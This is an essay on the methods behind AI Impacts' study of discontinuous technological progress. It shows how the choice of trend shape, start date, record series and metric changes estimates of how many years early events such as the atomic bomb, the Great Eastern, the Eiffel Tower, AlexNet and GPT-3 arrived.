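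These rates compound continuously, so the factor for ten years is e^(10k), where k is the rate. This gives slightly higher factors than those in the table. In most fields, a new record less than 3.5 times the old one is enough for a moderate discontinuity. At the average rate the required factor is about 7, and at the rate for computer chips it is nearly 40. The threshold ranges from a treatment 22 per cent better than the last in the slowest field to a system more than two billion times better in the fastest.

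Large discontinuities are out of reach for most of these fields. Even at 5 per cent a year, a century of progress is an improvement of about 150 times, and more than nine in ten of the fields improve faster than 5 per cent a year. Of the ten events on Grace's list, only nuclear weapons beat the previous record by such a factor. The other nine qualify because their metrics had been improving very slowly. The power of explosives per unit of weight had also grown slowly, by about 0.1 per cent a year since the year 800, so a new explosive only 12 per cent more powerful than the last would have been worth a century of progress. If explosives had improved at the average rate that Singh and colleagues found, the atomic bomb would have been worth about 40 years, and AI Impacts would have classed it as a moderate discontinuity.

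## How the shape of the trend changes the answer

AI Impacts' figure of about 7,000 years for the atomic bomb is based on an exponential trend, in which explosives improved by a constant percentage each year. With a linear trend, in which they improved by a constant amount each year, the same three data points imply that the jump would equal 3.8 million years of progress. Mathematically, a linear trend always gives a larger figure than an exponential one for a rising metric, and a smaller figure for a falling metric such as travel time.

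### Why the order is always the same

Write x for the factor by which the metric grew along the prior trend (ml / m0), y for the factor by which it grew in the jump (m1 / ml), and T for the length of the prior trend in years (tl − t0). Before subtracting the years since the last record, the two formulas become:

Linear years = T × (y − 1) / (1 − 1/x)

Exponential years = T × ln y / ln x

When the metric rises, x and y are both greater than 1. The natural logarithm of y is the area under the curve 1/u between u = 1 and u = y. The curve is never higher than 1 in that range, so the area is at most that of a rectangle of height 1, which is y − 1. The area under the curve 1/u² between u = 1 and u = x is 1 − 1/x. That curve is never higher than 1/u there, so 1 − 1/x is at most ln x. The linear formula therefore has the larger numerator and the smaller denominator, so it gives the larger result.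 The same number of years is then subtracted from both results, so the linear one remains larger.

For small changes, the shape of the trend hardly matters. If a metric grows by 10 per cent over a prior trend of length T and then jumps by another 10 per cent, the linear formula gives 1.1 × T and the exponential formula gives T. But if the metric doubles and then jumps tenfold, the linear formula gives 18 × T and the exponential formula gives 3.3 × T.

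When the metric falls, x and y are less than 1, and the formulas are easier to read with the signs reversed:

Linear years = T × (1 − y) / (1/x − 1)

Exponential years = T × ln(1/y) / ln(1/x)

The same two inequalities now make the linear numerator smaller and the linear denominator larger, so the exponential result is larger. The linear result also has an upper limit, because travel time can't fall below zero and so 1 − y can't exceed 1, however fast the new vehicle is.

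The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic shows how much the choice of trend can change the result. AI Impacts used a linear trend in average speed and got a jump of 351 years. Recalculating from the same data gives 101 years with an exponential trend and 28 years with a linear trend in the time needed to cover a fixed distance.

Speed is the reciprocal of time, so linear trends in speed and in time are straight lines through different powers of the same metric, with the logarithm between them. For a rising metric, a higher power always makes the jump equal to more years of progress, because it stretches the top of the scale, where the jump is, more than the bottom, where the earlier progress is.

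### Nuclear weapons

AI Impacts measures explosives by relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT needed to match a given weight of the explosive. Gunpowder, the earliest known explosive, enters the data at 0.5 in the year 800. Hexanitrobenzene, the most effective explosive before the atomic bomb, reached 1.85 in 1942, which makes the prior trend 1,142 years long. Three years later, in 1945, "Fat Man" reached 4,500.

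Exponential size = ln(4,500 / 1.85) × 1,142 / ln(1.85 / 0.5) − 3 ≈ 6,800 years

Linear size = (4,500 − 1.85) × 1,142 / (1.85 − 0.5) − 3 ≈ 3,805,000 years

AI Impacts says that a linear trend would still give more than three thousand years, which is true, but the actual figure is a thousand times larger.

The history of explosives before 1945 gives little help in choosing between a linear and an exponential trend. In 1371, halfway through the period, the linear trend is at 1.18 and the exponential one is at 0.96. AI Impacts' data omit many improvements between 800 and 1942, and even a complete series would have to be precise to distinguish curves that close together. But the curves diverge so quickly after the last data point that their estimates of the jump in years differ by a factor of about 560.

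Later weapons give a better reason to prefer the exponential figure. According to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), the best explosive of 1960 was 5 million times as potent as TNT, or about 1,100 times as potent as Fat Man. At the exponential rate from before the bomb, this second advance equals about 6,100 years of progress, a little less than the first. At the linear rate, it equals 4.2 billion years. The linear rate makes the second advance more than a thousand times the size of the first, even though the first multiplied explosive power by more.

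### The Great Eastern

A third trend shape is available for the steamship Great Eastern. AI Impacts uses tonnage by the "builder's old measurement", which calculates cargo capacity from a ship's length and width. The Royal Navy's largest warship measured 1,522 tons in 1637 and 3,853 tons in 1855, and the Great Eastern measured 22,990 tons in 1858.

The warships again stand in for the world's largest ships. This is justified because the passenger steamer Persia, a ship of 1855, was only slightly larger, at 3,996 tons.

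The table gives the size of the Great Eastern's jump under four trends, each drawn through the Navy's records of 1637 and 1855. The last column gives each trend's tonnage in 1746, the midpoint, when the Navy's largest ship measured 1,921 tons. The results for tonnage and 1 / tonnage, and all the midpoint tonnages, are recalculated from AI Impacts' data.

| Shape | Quantity that follows a straight line | Great Eastern, years early | Tonnage in 1746 |
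|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tonnage | 1,787 | 2,688 |
| Exponential | Logarithm of tonnage | 416 | 2,422 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 / tonnage | 115 | 2,182 |
| Hyperbolic, steeper | 1 / tonnage³ | 11 | 1,880 |

AI Impacts chose the steeper hyperbola because 1 / tonnage³ looked fairly straight on a graph, and the midpoint supports that choice. Warships grew slowly at first and much faster later, so the linear and exponential trends both give tonnages that are far too high at the midpoint.

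The 11-year figure is still a poor measure of how unusual the Great Eastern was, because the hyperbola it is measured against reaches infinity in 1869. Any ship launched in 1858, however large, could be at most about 11 years ahead of that curve. An infinitely large ship would have been only 25 days further ahead than the Great Eastern. AI Impacts gets 13 years when it measures ships by weight instead of tonnage, and the same limit applies.

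Although the curve described the past best, it was useless as a forecast within two decades. It reached infinity in 1869, but the Navy's largest ship in 1876 measured only 8,946 tons. The exponential trend from 1637 to 1855 fit the past less well, but extending it to 1876 gives about 4,200 tons, which is too low by a factor of about two.

Applying the hyperbola to the Great Eastern raises a further problem. The linear and exponential formulas require only a limit on how fast the world record rose on average, which the comparison with the Persia provides. The hyperbola also depends on the path between the endpoints, and the largest merchant ships may have followed a different path from the largest warships.

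AI Impacts finds no discontinuity of more than ten years in warship tonnage or weight when it measures them against the hyperbola. The largest jump in tonnage, set by the ironclad Warrior in 1860, falls from 77 years to nine. The two warship series supply 19 of the 88 discontinuities in the study, so using the hyperbola for both would remove more than a fifth of the total.

### The ten events with one shape

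AI Impacts used an exponential trend for three of its ten large robust events and a linear trend for the other seven. The following table shows all ten under both shapes, recalculated from the study's published spreadsheet with the same start dates. A few of the linear figures differ slightly from the published ones.

| Event | Shape AI Impacts used | Linear size in years | Exponential size in years |
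|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Exponential | 35,775 | 8,510 |
| Great Eastern (tonnage) | Exponential | 1,787 | 416 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Linear | 2,083 | 203 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Linear | 1,329 | 12 |
| Paris Gun | Linear | 227 | 61 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight | Linear | 351 | 101 |
| George Washington Bridge | Linear | 132 | 54 |
| First nuclear weapons | Exponential | 3,805,099 | 6,802 |
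| First intercontinental ballistic missile | Linear | 524 | 28 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Linear | 140 | 33 |

If we treat every past trend as exponential, five of the ten jumps fall below a century, though all stay above ten years. The 1919 flight stays above a century by less than a year.

The figure for the second telegraph cable falls furthest because its prior trend includes the first cable. The record for sending a short message had risen 41-fold in 17 years, almost entirely because of the first cable. If the trend is treated as exponential, that is growth of about 24 per cent a year, and a further 78-fold improvement takes only 20 years, eight of which had already passed. A linear trend also includes the first cable, but the second added far more speed in absolute terms, so on that trend it is still more than a thousand years early.

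For the missile, the prior trend is the speed of aeroplanes, which had roughly doubled from 138 to 288 knots in about eight years. If speed kept doubling at that pace, a 35-fold increase would take 40 years, and 12 of those had already passed, leaving 28. The George Washington Bridge and the Paris Gun were smaller jumps in slower trends. The longest bridge span had grown by 1.1 per cent a year, so the new bridge's 89 per cent gain equals 56 years of growth, or 54 after subtracting the two years since the last record. Altitude had grown by 1.4 per cent a year, so the gun's 2.5-fold gain is equal to 65 years of growth, or 61 after subtracting the four years since the last record.

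The record temperature for superconductors had doubled about every 24 years since 1911. The rise from 35 to 93 K is 1.4 doublings, or 34 years of progress at that rate, and it took one year. The jump was therefore worth 33 years if the trend was exponential, compared with 140 if it was linear. Two earlier records provide a partial test of which shape fits better. The record was 16 K in 1941, for which the linear trend gives 16.5 K and the exponential trend 9.8 K. It was 23.2 K in 1973, for which the linear trend gives 29.8 K and the exponential trend 24.4 K. Each trend is close to one record and far from the other, so this test doesn't show which estimate of the jump is right.

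Applying a linear trend throughout raises the count from ten to twelve. All ten events stay above a century, and two of the five that AI Impacts counted as moderate and robust join them. The Warrior rises to 148 years by tonnage. A set of pellets shot into space in 1957, which set an altitude record after a day of travel, rises from 35 years to about 10,200. If Grace's judgements of which jumps are robust stay the same, the number of large robust events is five when all the trends are exponential, ten with a mixture, and twelve when all are linear.

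### Times around the world

In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere collected record times for circling the Earth and measured four jumps in two ways. One treats the time as falling by a constant amount each year. The other uses the logarithm of the time, so each halving counts as the same amount of progress.

| Year | What changed | Years early, by time | Years early, by logarithm of time |
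|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | Later voyagers followed the first two explorers | 203 | 240 |
| 1870 | Liners and trains replaced long expeditions | 740 | 1,986 |
| 1931 | Aircraft replaced ships | 11 | 40.5 |
| 1961 | Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth | 1 | 27.5 |

The logarithm gives the larger figure in every case, as it must when the metric is falling. Sempere is most confident in the figures for 1931, because the data are good only from 1870 to 1961.

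Gagarin's flight crosses AI Impacts' ten-year threshold on a logarithmic scale but not on a linear one. On the linear scale, it took 31 hours off the previous record, which had been falling by 6.1 hours a year. That is equal to about five years of progress, four of which had already passed. On the logarithmic scale, it cut the time by a factor of about 18, which would have taken more than 31 years at the earlier pace.

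The figure of one year has the same defect as the Great Eastern's 11 years. The previous record was about 33 hours, so a trend that removes 6.1 hours a year reaches zero in just over five years. Even an instantaneous trip in 1961 would have been only about a year and a half early. Sempere notes that this trend would soon have predicted negative times, and considers an exponential or hyperbolic curve a more natural fit. This is a good reason to prefer the figure of 27.5 years to the figure of one year.

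### AlexNet and the scale of errors

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 an annual competition tested how well programs could name what the photographs showed. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat all earlier entries by a wide margin. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump against a linear trend on each of three scales. AlexNet was three years ahead of the trend in error rate, four years ahead in the logarithm of the error rate, and six years ahead in its reciprocal.

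The calculation uses only the best error rate in each of three years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives 28.2 per cent for 2010, Deep Learning Notes' *ImageNet and ILSVRC* gives about 25.8 per cent for 2011, and AI Impacts used 16.4 per cent for AlexNet. Each program had five guesses per photograph, and an error means all five were wrong.

| Scale | Progress, 2010 to 2011 | Progress, 2011 to 2012 | Years early |
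|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of error rate (base 2) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4.1 |
| Reciprocal of error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 |

Deep Learning Notes and AI Impacts' later page both report an error rate of 15.3 per cent for AlexNet's winning entry. With that figure, the jump equals three, five or seven years of progress at the prior rate, depending on the scale. All three results are well below ten years, so the choice of scale doesn't change the conclusion here.

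The prior trend consists of only two competitions before AlexNet, and any curve with two adjustable numbers can fit two points exactly. AI Impacts therefore could not judge the trend's shape from the data and relied on an argument about difficulty. Going from 50 per cent wrong to 49 should be easier than halving an error rate of 2 per cent, although both remove one percentage point. This makes the logarithm or the reciprocal of the error rate a more plausible measure than the raw rate.

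In Deep Learning Notes' list of winners, the error rate fell from 15.3 per cent in 2012 to about 2.25 per cent in 2017. The largest yearly improvement in that period was nearly eight times the smallest when measured in percentage points, about five and a half times by the reciprocal of the error rate, and about three and a half times by its logarithm. Progress was uneven on every scale but least uneven on the logarithmic one, which favours the estimate of four or five years.

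### Ways of choosing a shape

A researcher who can pick any curve can make almost any jump look small, as the steeper hyperbola does with the Great Eastern. AI Impacts guards against this by defaulting to a linear or exponential trend and generally not searching for curves that fit better.

The default limits the choice to two shapes, but they can give very different results. For each discontinuity, the study's spreadsheet splits a weight of 1 between the exponential and linear shapes, and the published size comes from the shape with more than half. For the Paris Gun, the exponential weight was 0.48, so AI Impacts published the linear figure of 227 years. A weight of 0.51 would have reduced that to 61 years and removed the gun from the list of ten. Applying the rule of leaning towards exponential trends in ambiguous cases could reasonably have had the same effect.

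All ten trends in the study that looked linear at some dates and exponential at others had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. Trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one. Real jumps may have disrupted the shape of those ten trends, or the researchers may have measured jumps from the wrong curve, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which.

Later data sometimes settle which trend to use. Later steamship voyages, described in *Description vs simulated prediction*, support a figure of 351 years rather than 101 for the first nonstop flight, at least as a description of what happened. This check works because steamships kept improving separately from aircraft. Nobody can check the trend in explosives this way, because AI Impacts' data include no comparable run of records for chemical explosives after 1945.

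Even a well-chosen shape may not last. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives a rule of thumb that, for a trend nobody understands, the median forecast for how much longer its present shape will last is the time since it last changed. In all ten large robust events, AI Impacts' figure extends the prior trend for longer than it had already lasted. For example, the superconductor trend was 75 years old, and the calculation extends it by another 141. By this rule, each of these trends would more likely than not have changed shape before reaching the new record.

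A researcher can also choose the scale on which theory predicts steady progress, as AI Impacts did for image recognition. Even very simple theory can help. For example, travel times cannot be negative, which rules out a long linear decline.

Basing the trend on a stronger theory is riskier. A trend based on the accepted theory of superconductivity would have levelled off at about 30 K, so a material that superconducted at 93 K would have been infinitely many years early. That is a worse answer than either of the simple curves would have given. For explosives, the physics is sound, but it may mean that the earlier trend could never have reached the new level. AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump to the gap between the energy in chemical reactions and the energy in nuclear ones. If chemical explosives could never have reached 4,500 times the power of TNT, then 6,800 years is a measure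 of the jump's size and not an estimate of when chemists would have got there.

**Averages.** A researcher can also combine the two results instead of choosing one. The study's spreadsheet does this in two ways, using the weights described above. The arithmetic average multiplies each result by its weight and adds the products. The geometric average does the same with the logarithms of the results, then converts the sum back to years. The table below includes a 1999 experiment in which light travelled 17.6 million times slower through a material than through a vacuum. The previous record was 3,000 times slower.

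| Event | Weight on exponential | Linear | Exponential | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | 0.60 | 3,805,099 | 6,802 | 1,526,121 | 85,456 |
| Slow light, 1999 | 0.99 | about 195,800 | 37 | 1,995 | 40 |
| Second telegraph cable | 0.35 | 1,329 | 12 | 868 | 254 |
| George Washington Bridge | 0.40 | 132 | 54 | 101 | 92 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 0.35 | 140 | 33 | 103 | 85 |

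An unlikely trend shape can dominate the arithmetic average. AI Impacts was almost certain that the slow-light trend was exponential, which makes the 1999 record 37 years early, but the remaining weight of 0.01 on a linear trend raises the average to nearly 2,000 years. For the atomic bomb, a weight of 0.01 on the linear trend would raise the result from 6,800 years to about 45,000. The arithmetic average is still the right calculation for someone who wants the expected number of years and trusts the weights, but few researchers could justify choosing a weight of 0.01 over 0.001.

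The geometric average is less sensitive to enormous values, but small ones can pull it down sharply. For the second telegraph cable, the average is 254 years, although the trend shape with most of the weight gives 1,329. The geometric average also works only for positive numbers, and a record can be early on one shape and late on the other, which makes one of the values negative. Concorde's record for carrying passengers across the Atlantic was 19 years early with a linear trend and about two years late with an exponential one.

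All ten events also stay above a century with the arithmetic average, though the bridge and the superconductor barely do. Those two fall below a century with the geometric average, which leaves eight. Averaging therefore replaces the choice between two shapes with choices of weights and formula, and it hides how far apart the original answers were. Reporting both results, such as 33 and 140 years for the superconductor, shows that disagreement.

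## How the start date and the choice of series change the answer

AI Impacts gives two figures for the Eiffel Tower's jump, about 9,450 years and 54 years of progress at the prior rate. Both are based on a linear trend and the same rise in the height record, from 169 to 300 metres in 1889. They differ because they use different lists of records and different start dates for the prior trend.

### The Eiffel Tower

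AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* has one series for the tallest structure ever built and another for the tallest freestanding structure still standing at each date, which excludes radio masts held up by cables. The two series diverge after Lincoln Cathedral, which reached 160 metres in 1311. Several of the tallest church spires were later damaged and never replaced, so the tallest structures of the 1700s were shorter than earlier ones. The tallest-ever series has no entries between Lincoln and the Washington Monument in 1884, while the tallest-existing series includes several shorter churches from that period.

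For the tallest-ever series, AI Impacts drew the trend from a height of 5 metres in 10,000 BC to the monument's 169.3 metres:

(300 − 169.3) × 11,884 / (169.3 − 5) − 5 ≈ 9,449 years

For the tallest-existing series, it drew the trend from the church of St Nikolai in Hamburg, which reached 147.3 metres in 1874, to the same monument:

(300 − 169.3) × 10 / (169.3 − 147.3) − 5 ≈ 54 years

Most of the difference between the two results comes from the start date. The following table uses AI Impacts' data for the tallest-existing series and varies only the start date.

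| Start of trend | Height at start | Prior rate per year | Eiffel Tower, years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 5 m | 1.4 cm | 9,449 |
| 1647 | 142 m | 11.5 cm | 1,130 |
| 1874 | 147.3 m | 2.2 m | 54 |
| 1876 | 151 m | 2.3 m | 52 |

Only this series allows a late start. The tallest-ever series has no records between 1311 and 1884, so its latest possible start is Lincoln Cathedral, and starting there still makes the tower about 8,050 years early.

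The churches were also a reason for AI Impacts to start a new trend in 1874. St Nikolai was 224 years ahead of the trend from 10,000 BC, and Rouen Cathedral, only 3.7 metres taller, was 307 years ahead of it in 1876. AI Impacts usually treats two jumps in a row as a sign of a faster trend. But both churches were shorter than Lincoln Cathedral had been more than five centuries earlier, so these jumps only regained lost height.

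The 54-year figure is the better guide to how surprising the tower was, because builders in the 1880s were adding metres a year rather than centimetres. However, the figure is based on only four records.

The size of a jump also depends on the kind of structure being compared. The Burj Khalifa, a skyscraper in Dubai, was 90 years early as a building but 32 years early as a freestanding structure. The formula subtracts the age of the previous record, which was five years for buildings (509 metres) and 34 years for freestanding structures (553 metres). AI Impacts lists no jump for the Burj Khalifa among structures of every kind, because masts held up by cables had been the tallest on land from 1954 to 2008.

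### Moving only the start date

Altitude records allow a cleaner test of the start date's effect, because the series and the shape of the trend can stay the same. In 1944 a German V-2 rocket reached about 174 kilometres, roughly twice the height a V-2 had reached two years earlier. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) counts this as a jump of 11 years, using an exponential trend that starts in 1914. The table shows the size of the jump with two other start dates.

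| Start of trend | Altitude at start | Growth per year | V-2 of 1944, years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen balloon, 1783 | 2.7 km | 2.2% | 31 |
| German naval gun, 1914 | 17 km | 5.8% | 11 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 42.3 km | 2.9% | 24 |

Moving the start of the trend from 1914 to 1918 more than doubles the result, because the later start leaves out the Paris Gun's jump. Including that jump raises the prior rate, so the next jump counts as fewer years of progress.

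For the earlier V-2, of 1942, AI Impacts instead used a linear trend from 1783 and found a jump of 120 years. The same method would make the 1944 rocket about 170 years early rather than 11. AI Impacts had a reason to change methods, since the Paris Gun and the first V-2 were two large jumps in a row, but the change turned a large discontinuity into one that barely counts as moderate.

How early the first human spaceflight came depends on which of two plausible starts is used for the prior trend. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022), Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight was 23 years early compared with the exponential trend in rocket planes since 1951, but only five years early compared with the most recent of those planes, the X-15, which was improving faster. AI Impacts preferred the longer trend because the X-15 had set only two records before Gagarin's flight, one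 of them two weeks earlier.

AI Impacts preferred the shorter trend for Apollo 8, which flew to the Moon in 1968. Three flights from 1964 to 1966 had raised the altitude record from 336 to 1,369 kilometres, and at that pace Apollo 8 was five years early. Adding Gagarin's flight to the start of the trend makes the mission 19 years early. His record of 327 kilometres had lasted until 1964, so including it adds more than three years to the trend but only nine kilometres of progress. AI Impacts considered three records enough for people to suspect a new trend, so it did not count Apollo 8 as a robust discontinuity.

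The history of bridges requires this choice repeatedly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* uses the longest distance between two supports rather than a bridge's total length, partly because extra money can more easily add spans than lengthen each one. The record rose by about 0.25 feet a year before 1826 and 35 feet a year afterwards, with no clear turning point. AI Impacts divided this history into five periods, treated progress within each as linear, and found eight discontinuities.

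It then informally tried other linear trends. Five bridges remained discontinuities under every trend it tried: the Chakzam Bridge (1430), the Great Suspension Bridge (1834), the Niagara Clifton Bridge (1869), the George Washington Bridge (1931) and the Akashi Kaikyō Bridge (1998). The Menai, Wheeling and Golden Gate bridges did not, although the Menai Bridge was 146 years early in the original calculation, compared with only 14 years for the Niagara Clifton Bridge.

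A recalculation with other start dates helps explain this. These are not necessarily the alternatives that AI Impacts tried.

| Bridge | Original start | Years early | Other start | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menai, 1826 | 27 BC | 146 | 1377 | −364 |
| George Washington, 1931 | 1826 | 132 | 1869 | 166 |
| Golden Gate, 1937 | 1826 | 19 | 1929 | −5 |
| Akashi Kaikyō, 1998 | 1826 | 56 | 1929 | 19 |

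The record bridge span grew from 236 to 449 feet between 1377 and 1430, then stayed there for 396 years until the Menai Bridge added 128 feet. If the trend starts in 27 BC, those 128 feet equal 542 years of progress, more than the 396 years that passed, so the bridge is early. If the trend starts in 1377, the rapid growth before 1430 dominates the average, so the same 128 feet equal only 32 years of progress and the bridge is 364 years late.

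**Land speed.** AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds no jumps of more than ten years when the records are measured against one line through the whole history, but four when they are measured against several separate lines. These jumps, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, were all made by jet-powered cars. Just before the first two, the record had been rising by only 1.8 miles per hour a year, so a gain of 20 miles per hour within a year was enough to cross the ten-year threshold. The single line is steeper, so the same gain equals fewer years of progress.

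A later start date makes the Eiffel Tower's jump smaller, because progress had recently sped up, and the jet cars' jump larger, because progress had recently slowed. A researcher who always prefers recent data will therefore not consistently find larger or smaller jumps.

### Missing records

Anyone who chooses a start date assumes that the records around it are complete. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* shows how much can depend on this assumption. Two obscure earlier gins appear to have been much larger jumps than Whitney's 1793 gin, which is famous for transforming the American cotton industry.

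AI Impacts tracks how many pounds of cotton one worker can gin in a day. Its data start at 1 pound in 4000 BC and reach 32.5 pounds in 1747 with the foot gin. Output grew by about 0.06 per cent a year over that period. In 1788 Joseph Eve's gin, driven by animals, wind or water, reached 125 pounds. At the earlier rate, the increase from 32.5 to 125 pounds would have taken more than 2,200 years instead of 41.

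AI Impacts estimates that the foot gin and Eve's gin each arrived more than a thousand years early, but suspects that the jumps may only reflect gaps in the data. Its sources are mostly second-hand or third-hand claims, and it dated each figure by the date of the claim rather than the date the machine was built. If a lost document showed that workers were already ginning 30 pounds a day in 1700, the foot gin's jump would shrink to less than 90 years. The sudden progress might then belong to whatever machine first reached 30 pounds. To remove the jump altogether, historians would need to find a series of small improvements.

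The estimate for Whitney's gin also depends on those doubtful early records. AI Impacts found that an improved version, which reached 333 pounds in 1795, was 23 years early, assuming that the 1747 record marked the start of a faster trend. If the trend is instead measured from 4000 BC, the improved gin would be about 1,170 years early.

Whitney's original machine is itself missing from the series, because the usable figures all seem to describe later copies that other people had improved. If the original accounted for half of the improved version's gain over Eve's gin, it was 13 years early, and the improved version would no longer count as more than ten years early. If the original was almost as good as the improved version, it was up to 25 years early.

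Sometimes a researcher can show that a large jump is likely even if records are missing. A balloon reached 4,000 metres in 1784 and another reached 7,280 metres in 1803, a jump of 1,693 years. AI Impacts had not searched thoroughly for flights in between. But even if the record had risen steadily over those two decades, each year would have contained about 85 years of unexpected progress. If progress was uneven, at least one year contained more than that, so a large jump somewhere in the period is likely. By the same argument, the Paris Gun represents more than 50 years of unexpected progress for each of the four years since the previous record.

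This reasoning covers gaps between known records, but not unknown records from before the trend. In 1999 archaeologists found three Incan mummies at 6,739 metres, on the summit of the volcano Llullaillaco. People had therefore climbed that high by around 1500, long before European mountaineering records. In the series for human altitude, which includes mountains, the 1803 balloon rose only 8 per cent higher than the Incas had climbed. AI Impacts did not calculate a jump for the balloon flight, because nobody knows the earlier trend in Incan climbing.

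### When a new technology enters the series

A record series can also jump when a technology that was already improving first qualifies for it, as planes did when they gained the range to cross the Atlantic. The fastest ship had averaged about 26 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* gives the average speed of the first nonstop flight, in 1919, as 106 knots, a jump of 351 years.

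A rough calculation shows how the wait created the jump. The Wright brothers' first plane could reach about 26 knots. If planes gained speed steadily from then until 1919, they improved by about 5 knots a year, while the fastest ships had been gaining only 0.22 knots a year. Each year planes spent outside the series therefore added about 22 years to the jump they made on entering it. The real gains were less regular, but the scale is about right.

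Without the range requirement, planes would have entered the series at about the time they first matched the speed of ships. The record would then have begun to rise faster, with little or no jump. Because planes had to be able to fly the whole crossing before they counted, their faster rate of improvement appeared as a jump. A series for the speed of planes over any distance would include the same planes and show their improvement year by year.

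People can also create this kind of threshold. In September 1963 Craig Breedlove drove a jet-powered car at 407 miles per hour, but the international motoring federation's rules did not allow it as a record because the car had three wheels and its engine did not drive them. AI Impacts quotes an account of the confusion that followed, when there were three different land speed records. In December 1964 the car and motorcycle federations agreed to recognise the fastest vehicle running on wheels, whether or not its engine drove them. Under the older rule, jet-powered cars would never have entered the official series.

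When a new technology enters a series, researchers must also choose which earlier records to measure later jumps against. For the planes that set Atlantic records in 1938 and 1945, AI Impacts left out the ships and started the trend in 1919. For the intercontinental missile of 1957, it started the trend in 1937 and got a jump of about 520 years. Starting in 1919 would give about 1,400 years, and including the steamships back to 1841 would give about 3,600. The start date changes the figure by a factor of about seven, but the jump is classed as large in all three cases.

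### Can a choice of metric make anything look smooth?

If every series depends on such choices, a determined researcher might be able to get any answer. Nuño Sempere faced this objection in 2020, after classifying 50 technologies by whether their progress had been discontinuous. One critic argued in the online discussion that the distinction was close to useless because, with enough archival research, hindsight and variables, people can show that almost any development was continuous. The critic's example was the coronavirus pandemic, which counted as continuous because case numbers followed a smooth curve.

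The critic proposed asking whether a development's effects were sudden for other large groups and their decision-making. Progress in shipbuilding may have been gradual in Europe, but its effects were sudden for the Aztecs. Even if a few specialists watched a number rise without knowing where it would lead, the result can still be sudden for everyone else.

Sempere replied that he had not been looking for smooth curves. He counted radar as a discontinuity, for example, because it progressed so quickly during the Second World War, even though engineers improved it step by step. Radar also met the critic's own test, since German submarines became much less effective once the Allies deployed it. Sempere added that any bias towards continuity would make his count of discontinuities too low, so the count would still be a lower bound.

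This is a better defence of his classification than of a figure in years. Sempere relied on his own judgement of each technology and did not limit himself to what he could measure. He conceded that some of the criticism might apply to AI Impacts, which did not count printing as a large, robust discontinuity.

The opposite problem arises as well, because a researcher who tries enough metrics will eventually find one with a jump. About 32 per cent of the trends in AI Impacts' study had at least one large, robust discontinuity. Suppose that a technology has five metrics and that each independently has the same chance of containing one:

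Chance of at least one jump = 1 − 0.68^5 ≈ 85%

Chance of at least one metric without a jump = 1 − 0.32^5 ≈ 99.7%

In this example, people on both sides could usually find a metric to support them. Real metrics for the same technology tend to move together, which makes such a mixture less likely, and AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to jump. Still, we learn little from finding that some metric jumped or stayed smooth unless we know how many metrics somebody tried. An AI Impacts researcher made the related point in the discussion that some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, are much broader than others, such as condoms, and that a broad category would probably contain a discontinuity somewhere even if discontinuities were rare.

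AI Impacts tried to limit the problem by ruling out metrics constructed to contain a jump. Its example is weekly seltzer deliveries from one grocery shop to Katja Grace's street, over the period when her household discovered the shop was the cheapest. For cotton gins, it was most interested in measures that people were trying to improve, such as the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cotton, but the data were too poor, so it used pounds of cotton per worker per day.

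The substitute favours Eve's gin, because it ignores the cost of the machine and of the animals that often powered it. It also ignores the damage that Whitney's gin did to the fibres. On the broader measure of cost, AI Impacts doubted that Whitney's gin was a large jump. American cotton production was already growing quickly before 1793 and continued on much the same trend afterwards, and planters kept using foot gins for at least sixty years. A good reason for preferring a metric can therefore help settle which result matters, but the data needed to apply that metric may still be missing.

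The participants also discussed GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. One argued that its accuracy in predicting text had continued an existing trend, so it was not a discontinuity on the usual metric. Another replied that a jump in any strategically important ability would count, and that a model could follow the trend in predicting text and still advance suddenly in reasoning or writing code. The first accepted that this was possible, and both thought GPT-3 was probably not a discontinuity.

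GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The largest earlier language model, which was only about four months older, had 17 billion, and a leading model of the previous year had 1.5 billion. If size was growing exponentially at the pace set by those two earlier models, another tenfold increase would take about a year, so GPT-3 was less than a year early even in size, which had seemed more likely to show a jump.

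Critics of smooth trends also argue that people can overlook a technology while it gradually improves. Early cars were so poor that most people paid them little notice, and then cars replaced horses. A record of gradual improvement in cars would be little comfort to anyone whose living depended on horses. The reply is that in important fields people usually start to watch and invest in a new technology before it overtakes the old one, so they can see the two curves approaching each other. Transatlantic flight fits this reply fairly well. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the first crossing and suspended it during the First World War, so by 1919 plenty of people expected a plane to make it.

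## Scaling a jump by the noise in the trend

A jump's size in years of progress depends on how fast the metric had been moving, but not on how closely it had followed its trend, so two ten-year jumps can differ greatly in how surprising they are. A record ten years ahead of the trend is extraordinary if the metric has stayed close to that trend for decades, but routine if earlier records have often come ten years early or late. The main alternative measure accounts for this by dividing the jump by the noise in the trend.

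### Residuals

The usual way to draw the trend is by least squares. A residual is the gap between an observed value and the value that the line gives for that date, and the least-squares line is the one that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. The typical size of the residuals is their standard deviation, s:

s = √(sum of squared residuals / (n − 2))

Here n is the number of records. The formula subtracts 2 because fitting the line already used the data to set two numbers, its slope and height.

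Dividing a jump's distance above the line by s expresses it in standard deviations. This has a simple link to years. If the line rises by b units a year, a record D years ahead of it lies D × b units above it, so:

Size in standard deviations = D × b / s

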